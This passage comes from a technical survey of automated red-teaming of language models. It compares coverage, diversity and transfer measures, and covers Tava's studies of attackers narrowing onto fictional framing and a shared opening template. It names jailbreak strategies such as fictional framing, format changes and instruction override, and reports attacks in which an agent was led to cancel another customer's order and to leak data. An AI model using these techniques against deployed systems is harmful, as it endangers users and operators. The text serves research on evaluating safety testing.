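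The method fills cells by adapting prompts from other cells, so one or a few tricks can fill the whole grid. To limit this, Samvelyan and colleagues discarded the rewrites whose wording was too close to the original, about 24% of them. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU, a measure of repeated wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79 as near-identical prompts filled many cells. The filter checks only wording, so a reworded trick can still pass.

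The grid also labels each prompt with the risk and style that the method requested, and no classifier checks these labels. One of the two success judges required the answer to violate the assigned risk category, and it gave similar success rates. Neither judge checked the style.

In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang and colleagues train attackers using a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 styles, or 154 cells. Four attackers divide the styles between them, and each attempt begins with an instruction naming a risk and a style. One model then judges the harm and the risk category, and another judges the style. The reward is the product of the probabilities that the answer is harmful, that it falls in the requested category, and that the prompt uses the requested style. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, for example, give a reward of 0.36. A successful attack therefore gets little reward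 if it uses the wrong style.

To score an attacker, Wang and colleagues keep the prompt with the highest harm score in each cell. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a prompt, and the QD-Score is the sum of the kept prompts' harm scores, with a maximum of 154. The table gives results against Llama-3.1-8B. Its last column is the QD-Score divided by the number of filled cells.

| Attacker | QD-Score | Coverage | Mean harm score per filled cell |
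|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.2 | 60% | 0.56 |
| The same, told which cell to attempt | 64.0 | 75% | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning on success | 64.2 | 58% | 0.72 |
| Sampling in proportion to reward | 80.2 | 74% | 0.70 |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 102.2 | 96% | 0.69 |

The new method had the highest QD-Score because it filled more cells. The prompts in those cells were no more harmful on average than those from the other two methods that used reinforcement learning.

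A filled cell also doesn't confirm a successful attack, because this definition of coverage sets no minimum harm score. Against another defender, Gemma-2-9B, the original public prompts covered 12% of the grid with a QD-Score of 2.2. That is an average score of about 0.12 per filled cell, so most of those cells must have held attacks that the judge scored as likely failures. Wang and colleagues also plot how many prompts exceed each harm threshold, which is more informative than coverage alone.

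To check the style labels, a model not used in training relabeled the attacks. The new method's QD-Score against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 102.2 to 96.2, and that of proportional sampling fell from 80.2 to 71.7. The new method still scored higher, so its advantage does not depend on one style judge. However, the harm scores and risk categories still came from the model that had supplied them during training.

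### When the tester supplies the goals

If the tester gives the attacker a goal in every category, high coverage may reflect the list of goals more than anything the attacker discovered. Suppose an attacker knows one trick, which works 30% of the time on any harm, and makes ten attempts in each category. It will succeed at least once in $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97%, of the categories, which is about 305 in a taxonomy of 314. If the tester supplies goals from only five categories, the same attacker can reach at most five.

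*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 314 categories, the most specific level of the AIR taxonomy. Given a category's name, the system divides the category into scenarios and writes test prompts for them. It then chooses attack techniques from a library and replaces prompts that no longer fit the category. Its attacks succeeded 90% of the time against Llama-3-Instruct-8B, compared with 21% for prompts that people had curated for the same taxonomy.

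This is good evidence that the system can turn a category name into effective attacks. However, the figure of 314 describes the system's input, and Zhou and colleagues report success rates for 43 broader categories. Their evidence that the prompts are as varied as the human-curated ones is a plot of embeddings from three of those 43 categories. Such a plot mainly reflects topic, so it does not show whether the techniques varied.

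As with strategy labels, the measured coverage depends on how detailed the categories are. An attacker that succeeded in only one specific category within each of the 43 broad ones would cover 100% of the broad categories but 14% of the specific ones.

Wang and colleagues' results roughly indicate the size of this confound. The first two attackers in their table learned from the same data, but only the second received an instruction naming a cell. That instruction raised coverage by 15 percentage points against Llama-3.1-8B, and by 14 and 9 points against the other two defenders. The full method beat proportional sampling by 22 points against Llama-3.1-8B, and part of that gap may come from telling its attackers which cells to fill.

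*CART* (2026) first scans every risk category, then uses Thompson sampling to choose which to test next. It draws a plausible failure rate for each category based on the results so far and gives priority to categories with higher draws. Categories with few tests can still be chosen because their failure rates are uncertain, but those with many known failures tend to get priority. The distribution of successful attacks across categories therefore depends partly on where the system tested, so testers need the number of attempts in each category as well as the number of successes.

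### When coverage is informative

Coverage is more informative when the attacker chooses its own goals, as Perez and colleagues' attacker was free to do. If such an attacker's effective number of categories fell from six to two over several rounds, with equal samples from each round, it would have narrowed its choice of harms. Evaluators should categorize each failure by the defender's answer rather than the attacker's stated aim, because the aim can be misleading. Beutel and colleagues' attackers rarely drew out the harm they were assigned.

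*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) gives its system more freedom in attacking AI agents that use tools. The system proposes what an attacker might make the agent do, where to hide the malicious instruction and how to phrase it. The paper reports coverage of 98.4% of tools and 100% of environments, such as mailboxes and calendars, with a success rate of about 50%.

An agent has a definite list of tools, so tool coverage depends less on how someone chose to categorize harms. But the system reads that list from the agent's specification before attacking, so high coverage partly reflects a methodical search through known tools.

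When testers supply the goals, coverage is still useful for finding categories where an earlier attacker failed and a new one succeeds. Both attackers need the same goals, number of attempts and defender. Even then, apparent gains can come from luck. An earlier attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail in all 20 attempts at a category about 12% of the time. Another 20 attempts would probably produce a success without any retraining. Testers can run the earlier attacker again as a control and count only the categories where the new attacker succeeds more reliably.

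### New categories and new weaknesses

An attacker can succeed in a new risk category by exploiting an old weakness. Wang and colleagues divided the work between their attackers by style because one style usually transfers easily to different risks. Samvelyan and colleagues' method relies on the same transfer when it adapts a prompt about one crime to another. A newly reached category is still worth reporting because it changes what a malicious user could obtain. However, it counts as a new failure only if it passes the repair test, for example if a defender trained to refuse stories about fraud still writes stories containing instructions for making weapons.

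Attackers can also find new weaknesses in risk categories they have already covered. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B on 1,200 prompts from their grids, which reduced its failure rate on 300 prompts not used in training from 92% to 0.3%. They then ran the search again, and 39% of the prompts in the final grid succeeded. A 92% success rate in the first search leaves only about eight unsuccessful cells, too few to leave any of the ten risk categories without a success, so the second search had no new category to reach. Its prompts still succeeded after training that had stopped nearly all attacks of the earlier kind, which is strong evidence of weaknesses that the fine-tuning had not fixed.

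In Wei and colleagues' experiments, too, a search with wider coverage found fewer novel patterns. The search without a diversity requirement reached four categories and found six novel patterns, while the search without a coverage requirement reached two categories and found ten.

### Scoring P and Q by risk category

The taxonomy has ten categories. Suppose all four archived attacks seek help with fraud, and the tester gives attackers P and Q the same four goals. P still rewrites the archived fictional framing, and Q still changes the format of the answer. In the last column, the tester instead gives P one goal in each of four categories, including fraud, and the repair stops the fictional framing in all four.

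| Measure | P, fraud only | Q, fraud only | P, four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Effective number of categories | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Categories missing from the archive | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Attacks that still work after the repair | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

P and Q have the same coverage when they are given the same goals. When P is given the wider list, it covers four times as many categories as Q, including three new ones, although it still uses only the archived trick. The entire increase comes from the tester's choice of goals.

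## An experiment in which the measures disagree

The measures can disagree just as sharply about a real attacker as about the imaginary attackers P and Q. In two preprints, Chris Tava followed one kind of attacker through training and recorded its success, wording, meaning and strategies. Tava tried to reproduce the narrowing that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported in the first study, and looked for its cause in the second.

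### The set-up and attack diversity retention

The attacker is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the defender is the smaller Phi-4-mini-instruct. Both are open models. Each of the twelve rounds contains two attacker updates and then one defender update, so the attacker trains 24 times and the defender 12. The attacker's reward depends only on success. Its instructions state the goal and describe an authorised safety evaluation, but include no strategies.

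After every update, the attacker also writes eight attacks on each of 26 goals outside its training set. Tava tests these 208 attacks on the original, untrained defender, so any change in the success rate comes from the attacker.

Tava's main measure of variety is the comparison with the untrained attacker introduced earlier, called attack diversity retention, or ADR. For goal $g$ after update $u$, let $d_g(u)$ be the average cosine distance between all pairs of attacks on that goal. Then

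$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_g d_g(u)}{\sum_g d_g(0)},$$

where update 0 is the untrained attacker. In one run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137 over the 24 updates, which gives an ADR of 0.60. An ADR above 1 means that the attacks have become more varied than they were before training.

An attacker that had broken down and wrote the same nonsense every time would also have a low ADR, so Tava counted a run as narrowed only if the attacker still worked. First-try success had to be at least ten percentage points above the untrained attacker's, and the whole 95% confidence interval for ADR had to lie below 0.75. The share of invalid attacks also had to stay within a limit, and the defender could not have begun refusing harmless requests.

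### Three runs with a retrained defender

The first study repeated the experiment three times with different random seeds.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Length-matched ADR after round 4 | 1.29 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Length-matched ADR after round 8 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
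| Length-matched ADR after round 12 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-try success, untrained | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-try success after round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |

By round 12, the attackers had become far more successful but had lost 37% to 39% of their original spread. Attacks became less varied on at least 22 of the 25 goals that Tava could compare in every run, so a few unusual goals do not explain the average loss.

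ADR did not fall steadily. It rose to 1.41 after the first update in run 1 and to 1.66 after the second in run 2, and it stayed close to 1 before falling only in run 3. A tester who looked only at these early updates would have concluded that success-only training makes an attacker more varied. ADR may have risen because an attacker moving from one strategy to another uses both for a while, but Tava did not test this. Later in run 1, ADR climbed from 0.66 to 0.83 between updates 16 and 18, then fell again.

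Longer attacks account for part of the decline. The average attack grew from about 215 characters to 410 in run 1, 258 in run 2 and 431 in run 3. Even before training, long attacks on a goal had closer embeddings than short ones (about 0.20 apart, compared with 0.25), so an attacker can lower its ADR by writing more. To control for length, Tava sorted pairs of attacks into three length bands and compared the trained and untrained attackers within each band.

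Length matching reduced the final loss of diversity to between 28% and 32%, and it made more difference earlier. In run 3, ADR was 0.79 after both round 4 and round 8, but the length-matched value was 0.99 each time, so nearly all the apparent narrowing up to then may have come from longer attacks. The correction is rough because the longest band has no upper limit, and in runs 1 and 3 at least 92% of the trained attacker's pairs fell into it from update 11 onwards. None of the three runs would have met Tava's criterion on the length-matched measure, since every confidence interval extended above 0.75. All three intervals lay below 1, which supports some narrowing but leaves its size uncertain.

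Tava stopped training at round 12, although the original plan allowed for more. The decision was partly about budget, but it came after Tava saw that the interval lay below 0.75 in every run at update 22. Stopping after a favourable result makes confidence intervals too optimistic, so the results look more certain than they are. Tava then drew another set of attacks for the final check, but between 47% and 74% of the texts in this set had already appeared in the previous one, so the check was not an independent test.

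Tava also counted near-duplicates, meaning attacks on the same goal whose cosine similarity exceeded 0.95. Their share rose from 4.5% to 21.2% in run 1, from 3.0% to 19.2% in run 2 and from zero to 13.0% in run 3. A filter that removed only near-duplicates would therefore have kept most of the batch, even though its spread had fallen by more than a third.

**Strategies.** A program labeled each successful attack by comparing the attack's embedding with those of seven short descriptions and choosing the closest. The most common strategy changed during training, as these shares from the three runs combined show.

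| Stage of training | Successes | Format transformation | Hypothetical framing | Instruction override | Contextual manipulation | Role-play, obfuscation or authority claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 65% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 5% |
| First three updates | 541 | 53% | 14% | 17% | 10% | 5% |
| Last three updates | 5,616 | 16% | 63% | 8% | 11% | 2% |

Hypothetical framing covers fiction, thought experiments and other invented settings. Its share rose by a similar amount among short, medium and long attacks, so the growth in length does not explain the shift. The first row is a rough estimate because the untrained attackers succeeded only 20 times.

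The runs differed greatly, which the combined figures don't show. At the last update, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes in run 1 but only 32% in run 3, where contextual manipulation (a harmless-looking backstory) made up another 30%. The effective number of strategies, calculated from Tava's entropy figures, was about two late in run 1 and about four in run 3. Yet both runs had a final ADR of 0.63, so a tester who ranked them by embedding distance would have rated them equal.

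The labels may also have missed new techniques. Tava provided an "other" label for attacks that resembled none of the descriptions, but no successful attack in these samples received it. Either the attackers invented nothing outside the seven families, or the similarity threshold was too low to exclude any attack.

### Freezing the defender or slowing the attacker

The second study trained three more attackers. The first faced a retrained defender, as before. The second faced a frozen defender, and the third faced a retrained defender but learned at half the usual rate. Tava calls each attacker update an iteration, so each round has two iterations.

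| | Retrained defender | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| ADR at iteration 24, adjusted for length | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| First iteration with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Attacks that succeeded at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attacks that succeeded at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

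At iteration 12, retraining the defender seemed to preserve the variety of attacks. The attacker facing a retrained defender had lost 11% of its spread, and the one facing a frozen defender had lost 50%. By iteration 24, the losses were 45% and 48%. A fresh set of attacks at that point reversed the order, with a spread of 0.516 against the retrained defender and 0.562 against the frozen one, so there is no sign of a lasting difference. Tava had planned the iteration 12 comparison in advance and decided to continue after seeing its result, so the later comparison is exploratory.

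Tava concludes that defender updates delayed the narrowing by about six iterations but did not prevent it. The evidence that they did not prevent it is fairly good, because all four attackers that trained at the normal rate against a retrained defender, including the three in the first study, finished with an ADR between 0.55 and 0.64. The length of the delay is much less certain. In the first study, the ADR of attackers facing a retrained defender first fell below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11, hardly later than the frozen-defender attacker's at iteration 10. The attacker that took until iteration 16 was unusually slow.

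Chance has a large effect early in training. The retrained-defender and frozen-defender experiments used the same seed and were identical in design until the first defender update, after iteration 2. By then their ADRs already differed, at 0.92 and 1.07. Across the three runs of the first study, the standard deviation of ADR was 0.30 over the first two updates, 0.16 over the next six and 0.03 over the last four.

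At iteration 12, the four attackers facing a retrained defender averaged 0.763, with a standard deviation of 0.090. The attacker facing a frozen defender was at 0.496. It was 0.27 below that average, instead of the 0.40 gap in the table, but this is still about three standard deviations, so freezing the defender probably did speed up the narrowing. However, only one attacker faced a frozen defender, and its first two updates were exceptionally large, which may have started the narrowing early.

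The slower attacker appears to have kept much more variety, but it had also learned less. To separate the two effects, Tava compared the attackers at points in training where they were similarly successful. When 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded, average ADR was 0.87 with a retrained defender, 0.64 with a frozen one and 0.71 at half the learning rate. In this comparison, the slower attacker was less varied than the normal one, though each average covers only one to four points.

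The first of those figures also shows that success can improve a lot before variety falls. At iteration 8, the attacker facing a retrained defender succeeded within eight tries on 92% of goals, and its ADR was still 1.11.

### A more favourable result from self-play

Liu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from a changing defender. Their self-play attacker, described earlier, ended with a more even mix of strategies than an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Its embedding diversity, averaged over three runs, also did not show the same steady decline.

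The two experiments differ in how much the defender improves. Tava's defender received only about twelve small optimisation steps per round. During the last four iterations, 57% to 65% of the attacker's new prompts still succeeded, even though each update from round 8 onwards shifted the defender towards the preferred answer on all of the last 20 training pairs. Training does little to push an attacker away from a strategy that still works more than half the time. In Self-RedTeam, the defender learns at every step, and attacks succeed less often as training continues.

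The rewards differ too, because Liu and colleagues also reward their attacker for keeping the intent of its assigned request and for provoking refusals of harmless requests. Both rewards discourage the attacker from turning every request into the same attack. The attacker trained against their fixed defender increasingly strayed from its assigned requests.

Even in Self-RedTeam, a changing defender was not enough to preserve variety. The attacker normally reasons in private before writing, and a self-play version without that reasoning had the least varied attacks of all. Tava's result is therefore good evidence that light defender training does not prevent narrowing under a success-only reward. It does not rule out that stronger defender training would, either alone or combined with a different reward.

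Training against several defenders at once may also help. *GPT-Red* reports that a large set of robust defenders encouraged its attacker to look for weaknesses specific to each defender instead of settling on one attack that worked on all of them. In one demonstration, all nine defenders were frozen, which suggests that variety among defenders can matter even when none of them changes.

### Evidence that the reward drives the narrowing

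Tava considered six places in the training loop where the narrowing might begin, including the defender's updates, the selection of training examples and the embedding measure itself. The evidence points to the success-only reward, which moves the attacker towards the kinds of attack that work better than others.

The successful attacks were less varied than the full batch from the start. In each run of the first study, Tava compared the average distance between successful attacks with the average distance between all valid attacks on the same goals. The successful attacks were closer together at all 72 updates. Over the first three updates, their average distance was 73% to 87% of the average for all valid attacks, depending on the run. Training on the successes therefore pulls the attacker towards a narrower range of attacks than it has just written. The 72 comparisons come from only three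 attackers, so they are weaker evidence than 72 independent comparisons would be.

New attacks also succeeded more often when they resembled old successes. For each new attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous iteration and checked whether it had succeeded. When it had, the new attack was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed during iterations 2 to 12. The advantage was almost the same for all three attackers in the second study, and it did not shrink noticeably after a defender update. One would expect this if the defender's training left the main weaknesses in place.

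The third piece of evidence is that attacks came to share an opening. Tava identified the most common four-word opening at each iteration. With a retrained defender, this opening appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks over iterations 7 to 11, and in 83% to 88% over the last four iterations. It reached 80% to 92% with a frozen defender and 62% to 77% at half the learning rate. Attacks with other openings still worked late in training against the retrained defender, succeeding 52% of the time, compared with 62% for attacks with the most common opening.

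The way the training signal is calculated can explain how a ten-point advantage leads to near-total dominance. The signal compares each attack with the average for its group of 16. Suppose 14 attacks use the common opening and two do not, with those success rates. The group's expected success rate is

$$\frac{14 \times 0.62 + 2 \times 0.52}{16} \approx 0.61,$$

with a standard deviation of about 0.49. The average signal is then about +0.03 for the common opening and −0.18 for the others. Once an opening dominates, it almost sets the group average by itself, so training barely rewards it further but keeps pushing the alternatives down. Tava recorded this pattern. Attacks with the common opening had a positive average signal over iterations 9 to 14. Over iterations 17 to 21 their signal was near zero, and the alternatives averaged between −0.12 and −0.18.

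Tava ruled out some other explanations. The attacker trains on a random selection of at most 512 attacks per update, but these were as varied as the rest. Large, erratic updates cannot be the main cause, because the attacker trained at half the learning rate had almost none and still lost 30% of its spread.

The evidence that the reward causes the narrowing is indirect, because neither study changed the reward. An attacker may also get better at one kind of attack by repeating it, in which case the narrowing would cause some of the higher success. The evidence from strategy labels is mixed. If the reward drives the narrowing, a strategy that is overrepresented among the successes should become more common in the next batch. The correlation between a strategy's overrepresentation and its growth in the next batch was close to zero in the first study's runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). It ranged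 from 0.30 to 0.65 in the second study, which had one run for each condition. The clearest test would be to add a reward for variety and leave everything else unchanged.

It is also unclear why some attacks have the advantage. They may exploit a real weakness in the defender, or the judge may mislabel certain harmless answers as harmful. Tava used a single judge, and nobody checked its verdicts by hand.

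### Where the measures disagree

Tava's attackers became less varied in meaning, while their word overlap hardly changed. In the second study, the average distance between attacks on the same goal, measured by shared three-word runs, began at 0.95 and stayed between 0.98 and 1.04 times that value at every iteration for all three attackers. With a retrained defender, the average embedding distance fell from 0.211 to 0.109 over the same training.

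The word measure was already close to its maximum, and it would barely fall even if every attack opened with the same words and developed the same idea. For example, two 50-word attacks that share only their first four words have 2 of 94 distinct three-word runs in common, so their distance is 0.98. Counting openings detected the repetition because it covered only the part of the text that had become uniform.

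Strategy labels and embeddings also showed opposite changes in diversity. In one run of the first study, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of the strategies, which is the sum of their squared shares, fell from 0.400 to 0.277. This means the attacker spread its attempts more evenly across strategies, equivalent to going from 2.5 equally common strategies to 3.6. Over the same period, the average embedding distance between attacks with the same goal and strategy fell from 0.208 to 0.130, which means those attacks became more similar.

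The attacker may have settled on a single version of each strategy, which would not show up in labels this broad. Or the attacks may have become similar in length and tone while their techniques stayed varied. A second encoder and a person reading the attacks could help decide between these explanations, but Tava used neither. The labels come from the same encoder as ADR, so they are not an independent check.

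Attacks on different goals also became more alike. With a retrained defender, their average embedding distance fell from 0.232 to 0.136, even though the goals had not changed. ADR does not include these comparisons, but they and the shared openings suggest that the attacker was using the same template for many goals.

Coverage improved throughout. In the first study, the untrained attackers succeeded within eight tries on 15% to 23% of the 26 goals, and by the end all three succeeded on every goal. Since Tava supplied the goals, this shows only that the dominant strategies worked on a wide range of goals.

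The table sets out what a tester would probably have concluded from each measure alone.

| Measure | Change during training | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| First-try success | From at most 4% to between 58% and 85% | The attacker has improved greatly |
| Goals with a success in eight tries | From 15–23% to 100% | The attacker leaves no gaps |
| Distance in three-word runs | 0.98 to 1.04 times the starting value | Variety has not changed |
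| Near-duplicates | From 0–5% to 13–21% | Most attacks are still different |
| ADR | From 1 to 0.61–0.63 | The attacker has lost more than a third of its variety |
| Length-matched ADR | From 1 to 0.68–0.72 | The loss is real but smaller |
| Strategy labels, run 1 | One strategy reaches 79% of successes | The attacker depends on one trick |
| Strategy labels, run 3 | Four strategies have 17% to 32% each | The attacker uses a varied mix |
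| Commonest opening, retrained defender | From 7–16% in mid-training to 83–88% | One template has taken over |

Most of these conclusions are compatible if each is limited to what its measure detects. The attackers reached more goals, their attacks shared few phrases, and the attacks for each goal became more similar in meaning. No single one of these results is enough to determine whether the attackers were still finding new failures.

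It is unknown how far the pattern extends beyond these attackers. Both studies come from the same author and use the same implementation, the same pair of fairly small models, and attacks limited to a single message. Tava set aside a larger group of goals for a final test but did not run it.

### What ADR leaves open

ADR compares each batch only with the untrained attacker's attacks, not with those written in between. It therefore measures diversity within a batch rather than novelty across rounds, and it can be low whether the attacks are new or repeated. None of the untrained attackers' 20 successes used hypothetical framing, so the first successes with it were new by strategy label. By the last round, the attackers had used it thousands of times. An attacker that discovered hypothetical framing in round 12 and immediately used it for every attack could have had the same ADR as one that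 had been repeating it since round 4.

The comparison with the previous iteration's successes comes closer to measuring repetition. Over iterations 2 to 6 against the retrained defender, 13.4% of new attacks were most similar to an earlier success, compared with the 9.3% expected by chance given how few earlier attacks had succeeded. But this measure covers only the previous iteration, and an attack that resembles an old success may still exploit a different weakness.

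Tava stored the embedding of every training attack, so each success could be compared with the whole archive. Neither study reports making this comparison, or replaying late successes against a defender trained thoroughly on the early ones. The replay would show how many of the 5,616 successes in the last three updates exploited a failure that the first few rounds had not exposed.

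## Transfer to other models and tests against a retrained defender

Testers can observe which models the attacks work on instead of comparing the attacks' text. A transfer test uses held-out models, which the attacker never trained against. A retrained-defender test, the repair test described earlier, uses a copy of the defender that the tester has trained on the archive.

### Replaying attacks or running the attacker

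Researchers use "transfer" for two experiments. In a replay, the tester sends attacks that worked on the training defender unchanged to a held-out model. In a live run, the attacker writes new attacks against the held-out model and may read its replies. A replay therefore measures the attacks already found, while a live run measures the attacker's skill. An attacker in a live run may succeed with a trick it never used during training.

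Replaying saved attacks against another model and running the attacker live against it give similar results if the attacker writes one message without seeing a reply, because its prompts do not depend on which model receives them. The main difference then is that a replay usually includes only attacks that have already succeeded. In a conversation, the attacker can change its approach after a refusal, so a high live success rate does not show that its earlier attacks would work on another model.

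*GPT-Red* reports tests of OpenAI's self-play attacker using an attack developed in advance and in a live run. In the first test, the attacker developed its attack on a simulated copy of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then used that attack against the real agent and achieved all three of its aims, including cancelling another customer's order. In the live run, on ten unfamiliar data-theft scenarios, it extracted data from a coding agent in more scenarios than a general-purpose model prompted to attack did.

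### Strong transfer from a narrow attacker

Bullwinkel and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that an attacker can transfer well to other models while relying on few tricks. Their method, AdvGRPO, uses reinforcement learning to reward the attacker for eliciting harmful answers and for writing coherent prompts that keep to the assigned goal and strategy. They trained two 14-billion-parameter attackers against a frozen GPT-4.1, one that sends a single message and one that converses for up to five turns.

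The researchers then ran the attackers live on three held-out models. The run was evidently live because, in one printed conversation, the attacker asks about details that the held-out model has just made up. The table gives the share of HarmBench goals, then of AdvBench goals, on which each attacker succeeded. SEMA is a rival attacker that writes all its turns in advance.

| Attacker | GPT-4.1 (training defender) | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
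|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGRPO, single message | 79.5% / 79.1% | 67.5% / 77.5% | 61.0% / 71.6% | 68.5% / 69.1% |
| AdvGRPO, conversation | 91.0% / 90.0% | 82.0% / 90.8% | 88.5% / 92.5% | 86.0% / 88.3% |
| SEMA, conversation written in advance | 84.5% / 92.5% | 71.5% / 93.3% | 79.5% / 90.8% | 75.5% / 96.6% |

The conversational attacker succeeded on 82% to 93% of goals against models it had not encountered before. SEMA's conversations worked on 72% to 97% of goals, even though it wrote them without access to any replies. This suggests that much of the conversational attacker's transfer does not depend on adapting to each model, and that the models share weaknesses a fixed script can exploit.

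It is unclear how much of the transfer came from training. The conversational attacker already succeeded on about 60% of goals against GPT-4.1 before training, and Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report results for untrained attackers on the held-out models.

Their attackers converged on a narrow set of framings, but they measured diversity only for the single-message attacker, so this finding applies only to the transfer results in the first row (61% to 78%). The conversational attacker is probably narrow too, since its training starts from a single-message attacker and its printed conversation opens with the same kind of thriller plot.

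To test whether they could prevent the collapse, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three single-message attackers that differed only in how their training controlled entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the attacker's choice of each token (a word or part of a word) is. The first attacker had no remedy for the collapse. The second received a bonus for unpredictability in its first five tokens, where an attack's strategy usually becomes clear. For the third, the researchers rescaled the training signal on each token to keep overall entropy level. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks for every test goal.

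| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Entropy balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (higher means more repetition) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance on the same goal | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The evidence for a collapse is a steady fall in entropy during training and the researchers' reading of the attacks. These scores do not show one, because the table has no untrained attacker for comparison. Without a remedy, the attacker almost always presented the request as part of a thriller or crime novel. Entropy balancing did not change this. With the bonus, the attacker also used documentaries, training courses and consultants to frame the request, but the researchers judged these to be superficial variations on the same approach. A slightly larger bonus made the attacks incoherent.

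The arithmetic of entropy helps to explain why both remedies failed. If each attack has one strategy, the total entropy of the attacker's text is

$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{strategy}) + H(\text{text} \mid \text{strategy}),$$

where the last term is the variety of wording within a strategy. At 1.02 per token, an attack of 100 tokens has a total entropy of about 102. Choosing evenly among 35 strategies would account for only 3.6 of that. The bonus raised the total to about 160, and the attacker could produce the whole increase by rewording one plot.

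### What transfer reveals about novelty

Successful transfer shows that a weakness is widely shared and makes it less likely that the attacker has merely learned a quirk of one defender or judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge in training and a separate classifier for the tests, so exploiting the training judge's mistakes would not have been enough to score well. However, the same classifier judged every model, so its mistakes could look like successful transfer.

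A weakness that several models share can still be an old one. Fictional framing worked on all these models, but it is among the oldest attacks in the literature, and the attacker used it constantly. A transfer rate would stay high even if the attacker sent the same thriller plot in every round.

New failures can also have a low transfer rate. Suppose that in one round an attacker sends 100 rewordings of an archived trick that works on every held-out model. In the next round it drops that trick and finds ten weaknesses that only this defender has, such as a tendency to continue unfinished sentences. Its transfer rate falls from 100% to zero, even though only the second round found new failures. The defender's developer would want to fix all ten weaknesses, but filtering attacks by transfer would discard them.

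Testers can learn more by recording which models each attack works on. If one attack works on Phi and Llama and another works only on Gemma, they probably exploit different weaknesses. Fuzzing researchers used the same idea when they grouped crashes by how the crashes responded to changes in a program. Success on the same models is weaker evidence that two attacks exploit the same weakness, because unrelated attacks may also work on the same models. Three held-out models allow only eight patterns of success and failure, and testers need to try each attack several times on each model because a single lucky success can change the pattern.

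### The cross-attack matrix

A retrained defender is a better reference for novelty because the tester decides which failures it has learned to resist. Let $D_j$ be a defender trained on attacks from method $j$, and let $X_i$ be a set of attacks from method $i$. Each entry of the cross-attack matrix is the success rate of one set of attacks on one defender:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{|X_i|}\sum_{x \in X_i} s(x, D_j),$$

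where $s(x, D_j)$ is 1 if attack $x$ succeeds against $D_j$ and 0 otherwise. The matrix also needs a column for the original defender, $D_0$, because an attack that never worked will fail on every retrained defender too.

Comparing $M_{ij}$ with $M_{ji}$ helps show how far two methods' failures overlap. If method A's attacks succeed 30% of the time on a defender trained against B, and B's attacks succeed 1% of the time on a defender trained against A, then A found nearly all of B's failures and others that B missed. If both rates are 30%, each method found failures that the other missed. If both are close to zero, the methods found the same failures or the training made both defenders refuse almost everything.

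To measure novelty across rounds, the tester compares rounds instead of methods. The tester trains the defender on the archive up to round $t-1$, then runs the attacks from round $t$ against it. Attacks that still work are candidates for new failures.

A developer who retrains the defender between rounds can conclude that every success is new only if the training on earlier finds was thorough. Tava's defender trained lightly on a small sample of each round's successes, and more than half of the attacker's new prompts kept working. The tester therefore needs a separate copy of the defender, trained on the whole archive.

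Chance also affects replays because a defender's replies to the same attack vary. Suppose every attack works 30% of the time, and the tester keeps only those that succeeded on the first try. About 70% of them will fail on a second try even if the defender has not changed, and the tester may credit the repair with stopping them. Replaying the same attacks on the original defender reveals this effect. Drawing several replies to each attack reduces it, and *Active Attacks* draws five.

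### Active Attacks

*Active Attacks* includes a full cross-attack matrix. Its attacker has 1.5 billion parameters and receives no goals. For 5,000 steps, it learns by sampling prompts in proportion to reward, as in Lee and colleagues' method. After steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, the researchers fine-tune the defender on all the successful prompts so far. They pair each prompt with a refusal that the defender wrote when told to refuse.

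They then reset the attacker to its starting weights and empty its store of past prompts so that it does not keep using attacks that no longer work. After the fifth block, they train a final attacker on the successful prompts from all five.

The researchers compared this procedure with five others: prompting a model with five examples, fine-tuning it on public harmful prompts, plain reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus, and proportional sampling against a frozen defender. All the reinforcement-learning methods could query the judge equally often. For each method, the researchers fine-tuned four small defenders on 1,024 of its prompts, again paired with refusals, then attacked every defender with prompts from every method. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

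The paper reports how often the defenders resisted. The table converts those figures into attack success rates, averaged over the four defenders.

| Attacks from | Original defender | Trained on plain RL | Trained on novelty bonus | Trained on proportional sampling | Trained on Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning (RL) | 92.2% | 0.0% | 13.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| Novelty bonus | 81.5% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% | 0.7% |
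| Proportional sampling | 96.6% | 37.2% | 39.2% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
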